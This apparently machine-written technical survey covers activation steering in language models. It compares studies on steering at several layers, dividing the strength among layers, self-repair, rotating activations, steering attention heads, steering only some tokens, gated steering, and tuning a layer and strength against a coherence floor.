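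The separately trained groups are better evidence than the removals, because vectors trained together may depend on one another. Results from these groups suggest that editing four early layers can produce much of the effect of editing twelve for some moves, and that an operator could leave out layers 22 to 28 with little or no loss of control. If late edits damage fluency, leaving them out would be an easy way to reduce the damage, but Fawzi and colleagues don't report fluency for each group.

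### Removing a topic takes more than one edit

Steering at several layers makes most sense when the aim is to remove a feature. Suppose a topic feature has a strength of 4 after layer 10, and layers 12 and 15 each add 2. Removing the feature only after layer 10 still leaves a strength of 4 at the end. Removing it only after layer 15 leaves none, but five layers have already used it and may have written related information in other directions. Removing it after layers 10, 12 and 15 also leaves none at the end, and the layers in between have much less of it to use.

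Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They matched each layer's sparse-autoencoder features to the features with the most similar directions in the previous layer's output and in the current layer's attention and MLP outputs. This let them trace a topic back through the model to its possible sources.

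They then removed the sources and checked whether the later feature disappeared. Removing one of several active sources usually weakened the feature less than removing its only source. To switch off a feature with several sources completely, they generally had to remove all of them. This resembles self-repair, the tendency of later layers to cancel part of a change made earlier.

For the steering test, Laptev and colleagues asked the model to continue a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics while they suppressed scientific concepts. They rescaled the chosen features with

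$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\sum_i a_i f_i$$

where f is a feature's direction, a is its current strength, and r is the rescaling coefficient. An r of 0 removes the features and an r of 1 leaves them alone. GPT-4o-mini rated how much the text discussed scientific concepts and how coherent it was, and the researchers combined the two into a single score:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{topic}) \times \text{coherence}$$

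Multiplying by coherence prevents nonsense from counting as a successful removal.

The researchers compared edits at one layer with cumulative edits, which covered that layer and all earlier layers. Cumulative edits scored better and were less sensitive to r. Unlike the others in this section, this comparison was fair to single-layer edits, because the researchers tried different layers at each value of r and plotted the best. They didn't match total strength, but this matters less here than with a fixed steering vector, because the size of the edit is proportional to a and so shrinks at layers where earlier edits have already weakened the feature.

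Even so, the evidence is thin because it comes from one topic, one prompt and one small model. The cumulative edits also changed more features, so the benefit could come from covering more of the features related to the topic rather than from editing more layers. Another baseline in the study used only the ten features the researchers first picked by hand, but it doesn't help separate these explanations because those features already came from seven layers.

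Laptev and colleagues also tested adding topics instead of removing them. They tried to make the model write about anger, mental health, weddings or religion by adding fixed amounts of the matching features. Cumulative edits usually made the topic more prominent, but they could also make the text less coherent. We would expect this when added vectors accumulate in the residual stream. The layer where they had found the original feature wasn't always the best one to steer, so comparing cumulative edits with edits at that layer alone could have made single-layer steering look worse than it is.

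Laptev and colleagues suggest that several small edits disturb the activations less than one large edit with the same effect. Meng and colleagues had already used a similar idea to edit weights. Their 2022 method, MEMIT, changes thousands of facts stored in a model by spreading each change over the MLP weights of several consecutive layers. MEMIT is only a loose precedent for steering, because the effect of a changed weight depends on the layer's input, whereas steering adds the same vector whatever the text.

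### When to try more than one layer

| Study | Comparison | Total strength matched? | Single layer tuned by steering? | Did several layers do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | One, two and three layers | No | No | Usually in Llama, less often in Qwen |
| Kunda and colleagues | One layer and all layers | No | No | Clearly in one model of three |
| Fawzi and colleagues | One layer and twelve | Yes, by norm | No | Yes, for all seven moves |
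| Laptev and colleagues, removing a topic | One layer and all layers up to it | No | Yes | Yes, for one topic |

None of these studies both matched the total strength and tuned the single layer, so they don't show that several layers are better in general. They do support trying a second layer when a single one falls short, but the drops in Mistral and Qwen-32B show that adding layers can undo some or all of the benefit of steering.

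Gadgil and colleagues give practical reasons for editing only one layer: it takes less computation, has fewer settings to tune and avoids interactions between edits. Their results suggest that editing several layers might also help because the best layer varies between prompts. The best layer for an individual prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. If edits were spread over several layers, more prompts would have an edit near their best layer. However, each prompt would also be edited at layers that suit it less well, and choosing one layer per prompt might achieve the same coverage without those extra edits.

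Anyone considering a multi-layer edit should first find the best single layer and strength, testing on written answers if the model will be writing text. They should then add a second layer and reduce the strength at both, keeping the total strength about the same. The second layer is worth keeping if this gives more of the behaviour at the same fluency, or the same amount of the behaviour with better fluency. If the second layer helps only when both edits are at full strength, they should try a stronger edit at the original layer before concluding that both layers are needed.

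## How should strength be divided among several layers?

An operator who edits more layers usually has to lower the strength at each one, because vectors from neighbouring layers point in similar directions and their effects add up. When Nelwan and Wicaksono steered all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at full strength, its answers fell to chance level for five of six traits. Dividing the strength by the square root of 32 produced a modest improvement instead. The best way to divide the strength is less clear, and it probably differs between models.

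### Why one push may not reach the output

One reason to spread an edit across several layers is that the effect of editing a single layer can fade. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how well an emotion such as happiness described the story. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from each layer's activations, and used the probes' weights as steering vectors.

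When researchers pushed the model towards happiness at layer 8 alone, the probes detected the change there, but it disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings stayed the same. When they pushed at every layer from 7 to 14, the change lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair by the later layers.

The original evidence for self-repair comes from removing parts of a model's computation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalls facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They measured each attention block's contribution in two ways. First, they applied the unembedding to the block's output to see how much it directly raised the logit of the model's top token. Second, they replaced the block's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

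For most prompts and layers, replacing a block's output lowered the logit by less than the block had directly added to it, even though the replacement can also disrupt later blocks that use that output. If a block adds 3 to a logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 1, later blocks must have made up the other 2. In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the attention output at layer 18, and the attention block at layer 20 then contributed more to the top token's logit than before. Some later MLP blocks, which had been lowering that logit, lowered it less.

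*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of this compensation to the final normalisation. Removing a block's output can reduce the activation's norm, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream comes out larger. This can happen even if no later block changes its output.

These experiments removed something the model normally computes, whereas steering adds something. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence. It found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, what each layer adds tends to partly cancel what the layer just before it added, even without any intervention. The average cosine similarity between the two added vectors was about −0.2. If the vectors are the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added.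 The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the model, and it developed during training.

Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's output and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. A layer receives only the sum of everything written so far, which doesn't separate a steering vector from the previous layer's output, so an added vector could set off the same correction. However, the next layer reverses only some directions almost completely, and it reinforces a smaller set of others.

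Self-repair could explain why, in *Stories in Space*, difference-in-means vectors worked at a single layer but probe weights needed several. Perhaps the probe weights lay mostly along directions that the next layers reverse. Neither study checked this, so self-repair is a plausible cause of the fading, but nobody has isolated it.

There are other explanations. Each layer has its own probe, so a vector can remain in the residual stream while later probes measure happiness along a different direction. The stream's norm also grows with depth, so a fixed vector becomes a smaller part of it. And probe weights can point in a direction that the model barely uses, as the earlier comparison with difference-in-means showed. To distinguish self-repair from these explanations, a researcher could record the output of every later block with and without the edit. Under self-repair, the edit would shift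 those outputs in the direction opposite to the steering vector.

Steady cancellation can't explain the whole result. Suppose every layer removed half of any push it received. A push of 1 at layer 8 would shrink to 0.016 by layer 14. Pushes of 1 at each layer from 7 to 14 would build up to almost 2, but would then fade at the same rate over the remaining 17 layers. In the experiment, the pushes lasted to the output. Either later layers cancel less, or earlier layers had turned the push into something later layers preserve. Eight edits also give a larger total push than one, and Bigelow and colleagues don't report testing a single-layer edit with the same total push.

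### How the pushes add up

For small edits, the change in the last activation is approximately the sum of the individual pushes, each transformed by the layers above it:

$$\Delta h^{L} \approx \sum_{l\in S}\alpha_l\, J_l\, v^{l}$$

S is the set of edited layers, α_l is the strength at layer l, and J_l is a matrix that describes how the last activation responds to a small change at layer l. J_l would leave the vector unchanged if the later blocks didn't react to the edit, and it shrinks the vector if they counteract it. The formula becomes inaccurate for large edits, because an edit at one layer then changes how the model responds to the edit at the next.

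We can see the effect of the strength schedule by leaving out the transformations and adding four vectors of length 1. If they all point the same way, their sum has length 4. If they are all at right angles, it has length √4, or 2. For K vectors of length 1 with the same cosine similarity c between every two of them, the length is

$$\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\,c}$$

because the squared length contains K terms equal to 1 and K(K − 1) terms equal to c.

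| Strength at each of four layers | Same direction | Cosine similarity of 0.65 | Right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 1/√4 = 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

A single edit at strength 1 has length 1. When the strength is divided among K layers, dividing by the square root of K gives a combined edit of the same length only if the vectors are at right angles, and dividing by K does so only if they are parallel. The wrong choice makes the combined edit too strong or too weak, and the error grows with K. For 32 parallel vectors, square-root scaling makes the combined edit 5.7 times as long as a single edit.

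The middle column uses a measured value. Nelwan and Wicaksono found an average cosine similarity of 0.65 between the steering vectors at layers 13 to 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and up to 0.92 between neighbouring layers. In Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere with the same number of layers, the average was 0.61. Vectors from early layers were nearly at right angles. So in the middle of the model, where operators usually steer, dividing by K keeps the total closer to constant than dividing by the square root of K.

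Before steering, an operator can add up the chosen vectors, measure the length of the sum, and scale all the strengths so that this length matches that of a single-layer edit that already works. The resulting strengths are only a starting point for tuning, because the calculation leaves out how later layers transform each edit.

### Steering all 32 layers

Nelwan and Wicaksono tested two schedules, which set the strength at every edited layer to either 1 or 1/√K. They used the two models above and six traits, with 100 yes-or-no test questions per trait. For Llama with every layer steered, the table shows the average probability of the answer that matches the trait, in percent, and the change in the perplexity of the model's explanations.

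| Trait | Matching answer, unsteered | Matching answer, strength 1 | Matching answer, strength 1/√32 | Perplexity change, strength 1 | Perplexity change, strength 1/√32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be conscious | 81.7 | 50.5 | 90.0 | collapse | +2.6 |
| Christianity | 68.9 | 57.0 | 76.8 | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Wanting to create allies | 81.2 | 50.0 | 92.9 | collapse | +14.4 |
| Wanting to maximise its impact | 77.3 | 50.0 | 85.2 | +4,607 | +2.5 |
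| Conscientiousness | 82.1 | 50.5 | 90.0 | −17.0 | +6.8 |
| Wanting to become smarter | 74.2 | 50.0 | 85.6 | collapse | +4.8 |

At a strength of 1, the explanations collapsed for three traits and perplexity rose by thousands for a fourth. The lower perplexity for Christianity and conscientiousness may come from repetition.

For every trait except Christianity, the probability of the matching answer was between 50% and 51%. The matching answer is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others, so a model that gave the same answer to everything would score about 50%. This resembles the effect of a very large vector overwhelming the prompt at the last layer. Steering a smaller, fixed set of layers also seemed to push the model toward one answer, because it helped on questions whose matching answer was "Yes" and hurt on those whose matching answer was "No". The vectors probably still contained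 some preference for the word "Yes", which determined the answer when steering was too strong.

Steering every layer with the strength divided by √32 gained 9.2 points on average. The best fixed single layer for each trait gained 7.8 points at a strength of 1, even though Nelwan and Wicaksono picked it using the test answers. Steering every layer did slightly better without requiring a choice of layers, but it raised perplexity more, especially for the trait of wanting to create allies. They didn't test dividing by 32, which would be a sensible comparison judging by the cosine similarities.

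The trouble starts well before 32 layers. Here are Llama's average gains at a strength of 1 when the edited set contains the layers with the largest average effect on their own:

| Layers edited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the matching answer (points) | +7.8 | +8.9 | +4.4 | −4.0 | −11.0 |

Square-root scaling reduces the steering effect somewhat. On questions where the unsteered model gave the matching answer a probability below 99%, the fixed three-layer sets gained an average of 24.1 points at full strength and 20.1 points with scaling. Scaling also cut the largest average rise in perplexity for any trait from 180 to 9. That seems worth the smaller effect, although nearly all the severe damage came from one trait. Across the methods that Nelwan and Wicaksono tested, 942 explanations had a perplexity more than 100 above normal, all from runs at full strength,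 and 915 of them came from Llama steered towards creating allies.

Nelwan and Wicaksono summarise their results as "direction over magnitude". In the collapsed cases they traced, the text degenerated while the norm of the last activation stayed about the same as usual, so they argue that the steering direction had crowded out the rest of the activation. But the crowding depends on the steering strength, and reducing the strength prevented the collapse. Their logit analysis covers 11 questions for a single trait, which isn't enough to establish a general threshold.

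Nelwan and Wicaksono found that steering all the layers of Aya-Expanse-8B had little effect, with no trait changing by more than 1.2 points under either schedule. This is partly because Aya already gave the matching answer a probability of at least 99% on 80% of the questions. They also estimate that each edit shifts Aya's logits only about a tenth as much as Llama's.

Neither reason fully explains why the 32-layer edit had almost no effect on Aya. Steering only three layers at a strength of 1 raised conscientiousness by 12.6 points, and steering five lowered the score for creating allies by 32.7. The 32-layer edit included those same layers at the same strength. The pushes at the other layers may have cancelled the pushes at these layers, which the formula for the sum allows. The result needs repeating before anyone concludes that Aya is hard to break.

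### Choosing the layers and their number for each prompt

Nelwan and Wicaksono's main proposal is to choose a different set of layers for every prompt. Their simplest rule, a greedy one, is to steer each of the 32 layers alone, record how much each raises the probability of the matching answer, and take the K layers with the largest gains. This takes 32 steered runs per prompt, far fewer than would be needed to try every set of three layers.

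The greedy rule did almost as well as the full search. Across all test questions, its average gain from three layers was at most about 2.6 points lower than the full search's for any trait. On questions that left room for improvement, it achieved 93% to 100% of the best possible gain in Llama and 68% to 98% in Aya.

One reason is that neighbouring layers with similar vectors can replace each other, so many sets are nearly as good as the best one. The full search was also partly adjusting the strength. For 33% of these questions in Llama and 61% in Aya, the best set of three included one of the first three layers, where steering does almost nothing. Because the search had to choose three layers at a fixed strength, it could reduce the overall steering effect only by including one of these layers. A search that could also vary the strength might choose different layers.

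As a further check, they calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A layer's Shapley value is the average gain from adding it to the set, taken over every order in which the layers could be added. Suppose editing layer 14 alone gains 10 points, layer 17 alone gains 6, and both together gain 12. Layer 14 contributes 10 points if it is added first and 6 if it is added second, so its value is 8. Layer 17 contributes 6 if first and 2 if second, so its value is 4.

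For 91% to 100% of questions, depending on the trait and model, the layer with the highest Shapley value in the best three-layer set was also the strongest layer on its own. Testing layers one at a time therefore reliably finds the most important layer, and the choice of the third layer often matters little. This may not hold for larger sets, which the check didn't cover because trying every set of more than three layers would have taken too much compute.

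The greedy rule needs to know the matching answer, which an operator usually won't have. For actual use, Nelwan and Wicaksono extended W2S so that it ranks all the layers for a prompt instead of picking one, and trained a classifier to predict which answer the steering should favour. A gate then decides how many layers to edit:

1. Steer the top-ranked layer in a short test run. Record the probability of the predicted answer and the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".
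2. Add the next layer in the ranking and repeat the test.
3. Stop if the predicted answer gains less than 0.1 percentage points, if the combined probability is below 30%, or if it has just dropped by more than 30 points.
4. Use the number of layers that gave the predicted answer its highest probability, leaving out any step that failed the tests on the combined probability.

The gate tries at most five layers, or three if the unsteered model gives the predicted answer a probability below 50%. The combined probability of the two words is a rough check for broken output, because when it is low, the model is no longer answering the question. In practice, 86% of the decisions were based on the test for too small a gain. The gate used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya.

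Compared with always editing three layers, the gate cut Llama's average rise in perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6. It gave slightly larger gains for five traits, but the gain for creating allies fell from 15.9 to 10.6 points. For that trait, perplexity still rose by 20, down from 45 with three layers at full strength. Keeping three layers and dividing the strength by √3 held that rise to 3. Scaling the strength therefore protected the most fragile trait better than limiting the number of layers, but it reduced Llama's gains by about a quarter overall.

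### Counting the same change twice

Parallel vectors at different layers are a sign that the edits add the same change more than once. Each difference-in-means vector includes the difference built up in the layers below, so adding the full layer 12 vector after the layer 10 vector repeats most of the earlier edit.

Measurements in *Steering at the Source* suggest that this repetition can be almost complete. In a Qwen and a Llama model, the persona vector's direction in the residual stream changed up to a certain layer and then stayed stable until the output. The vectors computed from individual attention and MLP outputs after that layer were mostly at right angles to each other. Since these contributions point in different directions but leave the direction of the total stable, they must be fairly small. Adding the residual-stream vector at three of these later layers is therefore close to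 adding one vector at three times the strength.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct the double counting by recomputing the vectors after each edit, but the scores hardly changed. The first edit shifts both sides of each pair equally, so it cancels out of the new difference and the double counting remains.

It could work if the researcher compared different things. The useful quantity is how far the steered model still is from the target, which we can write as

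$$g^{l} = \bar{a}^{l}_{+} - \tilde{a}^{l}_{-}$$

The first term is the unsteered model's mean activation on examples with the behaviour. The second is the mean activation on examples without the behaviour, with all earlier edits in place. If those edits have made the two means equal at layer l, g is zero and the layer needs no further edit. Nguyen and colleagues didn't try this version.

Another remedy, which needs less computation, is to add only the difference between each edited layer's steering vector and the previous one's. With edits at layers 10, 14 and 18, this means adding the full vector v¹⁰ at layer 10, then v¹⁴ − v¹⁰ at layer 14 and v¹⁸ − v¹⁴ at layer 18. The three edits add up to exactly v¹⁸. This takes no extra runs of the model, because all the vectors already exist.

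The two remedies give different results when later layers respond to the first edit. In the previous section's example, the difference between the groups had a length of 1 after layer 10, 2 after layer 11 and 3 after layer 12, so the target is a shift of 3. The table shows the total shift if the edits don't affect what layers 11 and 12 add, and if the first edit causes each of them to add 1, as they normally do when the behaviour is present.

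| What the operator adds at layers 10, 11 and 12 | Later layers ignore the edits | Later layers add their usual part |
|---|---|---|
| Full vectors | 6 | 8 |
| Increments | 3 | 5 |
| The remaining gap | 3 | 3 |

Increments avoid double counting between vectors, but they can still overshoot when the model reproduces part of the behaviour by itself. They also can't make up for self-repair, because the operator sets them in advance. Adding the remaining gap handles both cases, but the operator must rerun the examples for every edited layer. It corrects only the average, so individual prompts could still receive too much or too little steering.

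Dividing an edit among several layers may also put strength into layers that have little effect. *Steering at the Source* computed vectors from the outputs of individual blocks and added each one back at its own block, one at a time. At a strength of 2.5, the vectors amplified the trait substantially at only one attention block, in layer 14 of the Llama model and layer 19 or 20 of the Qwen model. An operator who finds such a layer could try editing it alone before dividing the strength among several.

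## How can behaviour be changed with less loss of fluency?

An operator can usually keep more fluency by tuning the steering strength carefully and by editing less of the model's computation. The best evidence is for steering a few attention heads, because researchers compared it with other edits over a range of strengths. Switching the edit off for inputs that don't need it also works well, but it mainly protects unrelated text. The evidence for rotating activations and for skipping random tokens is weaker. With any of these methods, the operator still needs to check how strong an edit can be before the text breaks down.

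### More strength works until the text breaks

For a given vector and layer, raising the strength usually increases the behaviour at first. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tested a range of strengths for toxicity, fear and sadness in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The effect grew with strength, then levelled off at about the point where perplexity and repetition began to rise sharply. Beyond that point, higher strengths greatly reduce fluency for little extra effect. With steering vectors of length 1, the best strengths were just below that point, at 2 to 2.5 in Llama and 30 to 35 in Gemma, so a strength that works in one model can be useless in another.

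Methods, like layers, can be compared fairly only when they change behaviour equally or leave the text equally fluent, so each method has to be tried at several strengths.

### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared three steering methods with a written instruction and with fine-tuning. They tried to make models write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, in response to prompts like "Tell a story". They also tried, in a separate test, to make the models less toxic. They used four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. Another language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency.

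In the base models, steering introduced the concept but made the text much less fluent, partly because the models repeated themselves. One wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Of the three steering methods, contrastive activation addition best balanced the concept with fluency, but instructions and fine-tuning produced more of the concept and better text. All three steering methods, however, removed more toxicity than instructions or fine-tuning did.

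In the instruction-tuned models, steering barely increased the presence of the concept. The text stayed fluent, mostly because steering hardly changed it. Toxicity still fell a little.

Instruction-tuned models can still be steered, since many of the successful edits in earlier sections used them, including Llama 2 Chat. Macocco and colleagues edited the attention outputs or normalisation steps throughout the model instead of searching for a good layer, and they don't report testing a range of strengths. A stronger edit or a better layer might have worked. But their result shows that a method tested on a base model may fail on the chat version that people use.

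The study also gives a quick check for repetition, the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The carrot sentence has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6, and writing it twice lowers the ratio to 0.3. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with the fluency ratings, while perplexity had a correlation of 0. The ratio did well here because repetition was a common failure. It would miss nonsense made of varied words, and it tends to fall as texts get longer, so it is only useful for comparing texts of similar length.

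### Rotating activations instead of adding to them

Adding a vector usually changes the norm of the activation. In Selective Steering, Dang and Ngo rotate the activation instead, which leaves its norm unchanged. They choose two directions at right angles. One is a difference-in-means vector, taken from the layer whose vector agrees best with those of the other layers, and the other captures how these vectors vary between layers. If p and q are the activation's components along the two directions, a rotation by the angle θ gives

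$$p' = p\cos\theta - q\sin\theta, \qquad q' = p\sin\theta + q\cos\theta$$

Everything outside this plane stays the same. If p is 3 and q is 4, a rotation of 90 degrees changes them to −4 and 3, and the length within the plane remains 5.

Dang and Ngo rotate only at layers where the average activations of the two groups of examples have opposite signs along the main direction. A layer with averages of 2 and −1 qualifies, while a layer with averages of 5 and 2 doesn't. The gap is 3 in both, so the rule depends on where zero falls as well as on the size of the gap. The position of zero also affects what the rotation does. At the qualifying layer, a 180-degree rotation turns 2 into −2 and −1 into 1, moving the two groups in opposite directions, whereas adding a vector moves both the same way.

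Selective Steering was tested on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, at 10-degree steps around the full circle. Perplexity never rose above the paper's limit of 2. Angular steering, an earlier rotation method that edits layers throughout the model, often exceeded that limit, especially in the smallest models. On a compression test for repetitive text, Selective Steering came first or second in all eight models.

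Dang and Ngo partly credit this stability to the unchanged norm, arguing that angular steering distorts it. But the formula they give for angular steering also preserves the norm. It replaces the part of the activation inside the plane with a vector of the same length at a fixed angle, so components of 3 and 4 become 5 and 0 when that angle is zero. Angular steering points every activation in the same direction within the plane, while Selective Steering rotates every activation by the same amount and edits fewer layers. Editing fewer layers could by itself explain Selective Steering's better perplexity. The perplexity comparison also leaves out ordinary vector addition, so it doesn't show that rotating harms fluency less than adding a well-tuned vector.

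### Steering a few attention heads

*Steering at the Source* looks for the attention heads that produce a persona, such as a humorous or an evil one. For each head, the researchers compute a difference-in-means vector u from its output. The head's contribution to the residual stream is uW, where W is its share of the attention block's output matrix. They score head i by how strongly its contribution points along the block's total:

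$$s_i = (u_i W_i)\cdot\sum_j u_j W_j$$

Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and three in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B scored highly for all six personas tested. Switching off the high-scoring heads in Qwen's layer 20 made an instruction to adopt a persona much less effective, while coherence stayed stable.

They then compared steering these heads with steering elsewhere in the model, at a range of strengths. For each minimum coherence from 80 up, they found the highest persona score each method could reach, then averaged the results. The table shows two of the comparisons for strengthening a persona.

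| Where the edit is made | Humorous, Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinating, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |

Steering the selected heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama, counting attempts both to strengthen and to suppress personas. The three exceptions in Llama were attempts to strengthen the evil, flattering and hallucinating personas, where steering the residual stream after attention worked better.

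The researchers argue that a vector from the residual stream contains information unrelated to the persona, and that strong steering amplifies it. Adding αu to a head's output adds αuW to the residual stream, because the output matrix W is linear. So in these models, steering three heads in a layer is the same as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream right after attention. Unlike a vector taken from the residual stream, this one includes only what those heads contribute. An operator could simplify the method by computing this vector once and adding it like any other steering vector.

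The heads may be harder to find in other models. In Gemma-3-12B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, the researchers found such heads in several layers instead of one.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose heads by testing what they do to a long response. To find heads for writing in verse, they take a question with an instruction to answer in prose and the same question with an instruction to answer in verse, and record the model's response to each. They then run the prose prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the verse prompt. The head's score is

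$$\log P(\text{verse response}) - \log P(\text{prose response})$$

with both probabilities measured after the replacement. They repeat this for every head and steer the highest-scoring ones. A faster version estimates all the scores from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that models use in training to find how each part affects the result.

In Qwen-14B, steering the chosen heads with difference-in-means vectors made the model refuse harmless requests 46% of the time on average, compared with 20% for heads chosen with probes and 25% for random heads. For reducing flattery, the figures were 78%, 66% and 64%. In OLMo-13B, probes did slightly better for refusal, at 58% against 55%. The averages cover 120 settings, with ten strengths and from 1% to 100% of the heads, so they don't show how well each method works at its best. They also measure only whether steering succeeded,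 so they help with choosing heads but aren't evidence that the text stays fluent.

### Steering only some of the tokens

*A Coin Flip Per Token* keeps the vector and the layer but skips the edit at random tokens:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + m_t\,\alpha v$$

At each token t, m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Emotions needed more, and steering 70% of the tokens kept more than 75% of the effect. The results for Gemma-2-2B show the same difference between tasks:

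| Share of tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

When the share of steered tokens fell from 87% to 49%, the toxicity reduction shrank by a tenth, but the increase in fear shrank by more than half. In the toxicity test, skipping tokens preserved fluency, since Gemma's perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of steered tokens.

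It isn't clear that skipping tokens is better than steering all of them more weakly. The researchers set the strength for full steering near the point where the effect levels off, and kept it there when they skipped tokens. A weaker edit at every token might also have kept most of the toxicity reduction. When they tuned the strength separately for fear, the best value rose as they steered fewer tokens, which suggests that the total amount of steering matters. The two methods still need to be matched on behaviour and then compared on fluency.

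They also tried steering only the start of a random share of texts. Steering the first 32 tokens in 90% of texts covered 27% of all tokens and reduced toxicity by 0.230. Steering the first 64 tokens in half of the texts covered a similar share of tokens, 26%, but reduced toxicity by only 0.108. For toxicity, steering nearly every text mattered more than steering a long stretch of each one.

All of these tests used three safeguards, which may be more useful than the random skipping. After each edit, the researchers rescaled the activation to its original norm and limited its component along the steering vector. They also lowered the probability of tokens the model had already used. In one test on Gemma, the safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. The researchers report that the safeguards didn't weaken the steering. But limiting the component along the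 vector can reduce the change that the edit makes, so an operator who adds these safeguards should measure the behaviour again with them on.

### Steering only when the input needs it

Many edits act on every input, including those that never had the unwanted behaviour. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate that sets the strength separately for each token and layer. For an edit that adds a vector, it works like this:

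$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \sigma(\theta\cdot h + b)$$

The gate g applies a function σ to the output of a linear probe, giving a number between 0 and 1. For toxicity, the researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on the average activations of 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The gate is close to 0 for tokens the probe classifies as harmless, which almost removes the edit, and close to 1 for tokens it classifies as toxic. The late-layer gates described earlier have a similar form but were trained together with the edit.

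To compare methods fairly, the researchers varied the strength of each one. The table shows the lowest toxicity, in percent, that each method reached without raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by more than 5% or lowering the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 3%.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
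| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same with the gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| The same with the gate | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |

The gate helped in every case. But the perplexity limit applies to existing Wikipedia text, where the gate should be mostly closed, so it doesn't measure how fluently the model writes when the gate is open.

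In one example from the same study, the researchers steered a model towards refusing to discuss bananas. Without the gate, contrastive activation addition turned an unrelated story about an old man and his sons into text about computer code. With the gate, the model continued the story normally, even at twice the steering strength. But when a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas triggered the steering, the gated model wrote garbled text about numbers and files.

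The method also depends on the probe's accuracy. If the probe doesn't separate the two kinds of input, its output stays near 0.5 and the gate applies a medium-strength edit to every input. For the banana test, the researchers edited only layers where the probe was more than 75% accurate.

### Choosing a layer and strength with a coherence floor

Whatever method an operator uses, someone still has to choose its settings. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, provide a simple example. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, sarcasm and bullet points. With a final check added, their search has five steps:

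1. Shortlist a few layers. Subbiah and colleagues took layers 16 and 20 from earlier work, but the scores described earlier could also provide a shortlist.
2. Sweep the strength at each layer. They tried whole numbers from 1 to 5, generated answers to five questions at each setting, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the style and the coherence from 0 to 100.
3. Discard every setting with an average coherence below 75.
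4. Keep the setting with the strongest style, then try strengths up to 0.5 above and below it in steps of 0.1, with the same coherence floor.
5. Test the chosen setting on new prompts that require the kind of text the model will write in use.

The search stops early if a setting reaches a style score of 90 with acceptable coherence. Otherwise, it tests 10 settings in the coarse sweep and 10 new ones in the fine sweep, generating 100 answers in all. Testing every step of 0.1 from 0.5 to 5.5 at both layers would require 510 answers.

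Suppose the coarse sweep gives these invented scores:

| Strength | Layer 16: style | Layer 16: coherence | Layer 20: style | Layer 20: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95 | 15 | 96 |
| 2 | 46 | 91 | 35 | 92 |
| 3 | 70 | 84 | 55 | 86 |
| 4 | 86 | 60 | 72 | 77 |
| 5 | 90 | 35 | 81 | 58 |

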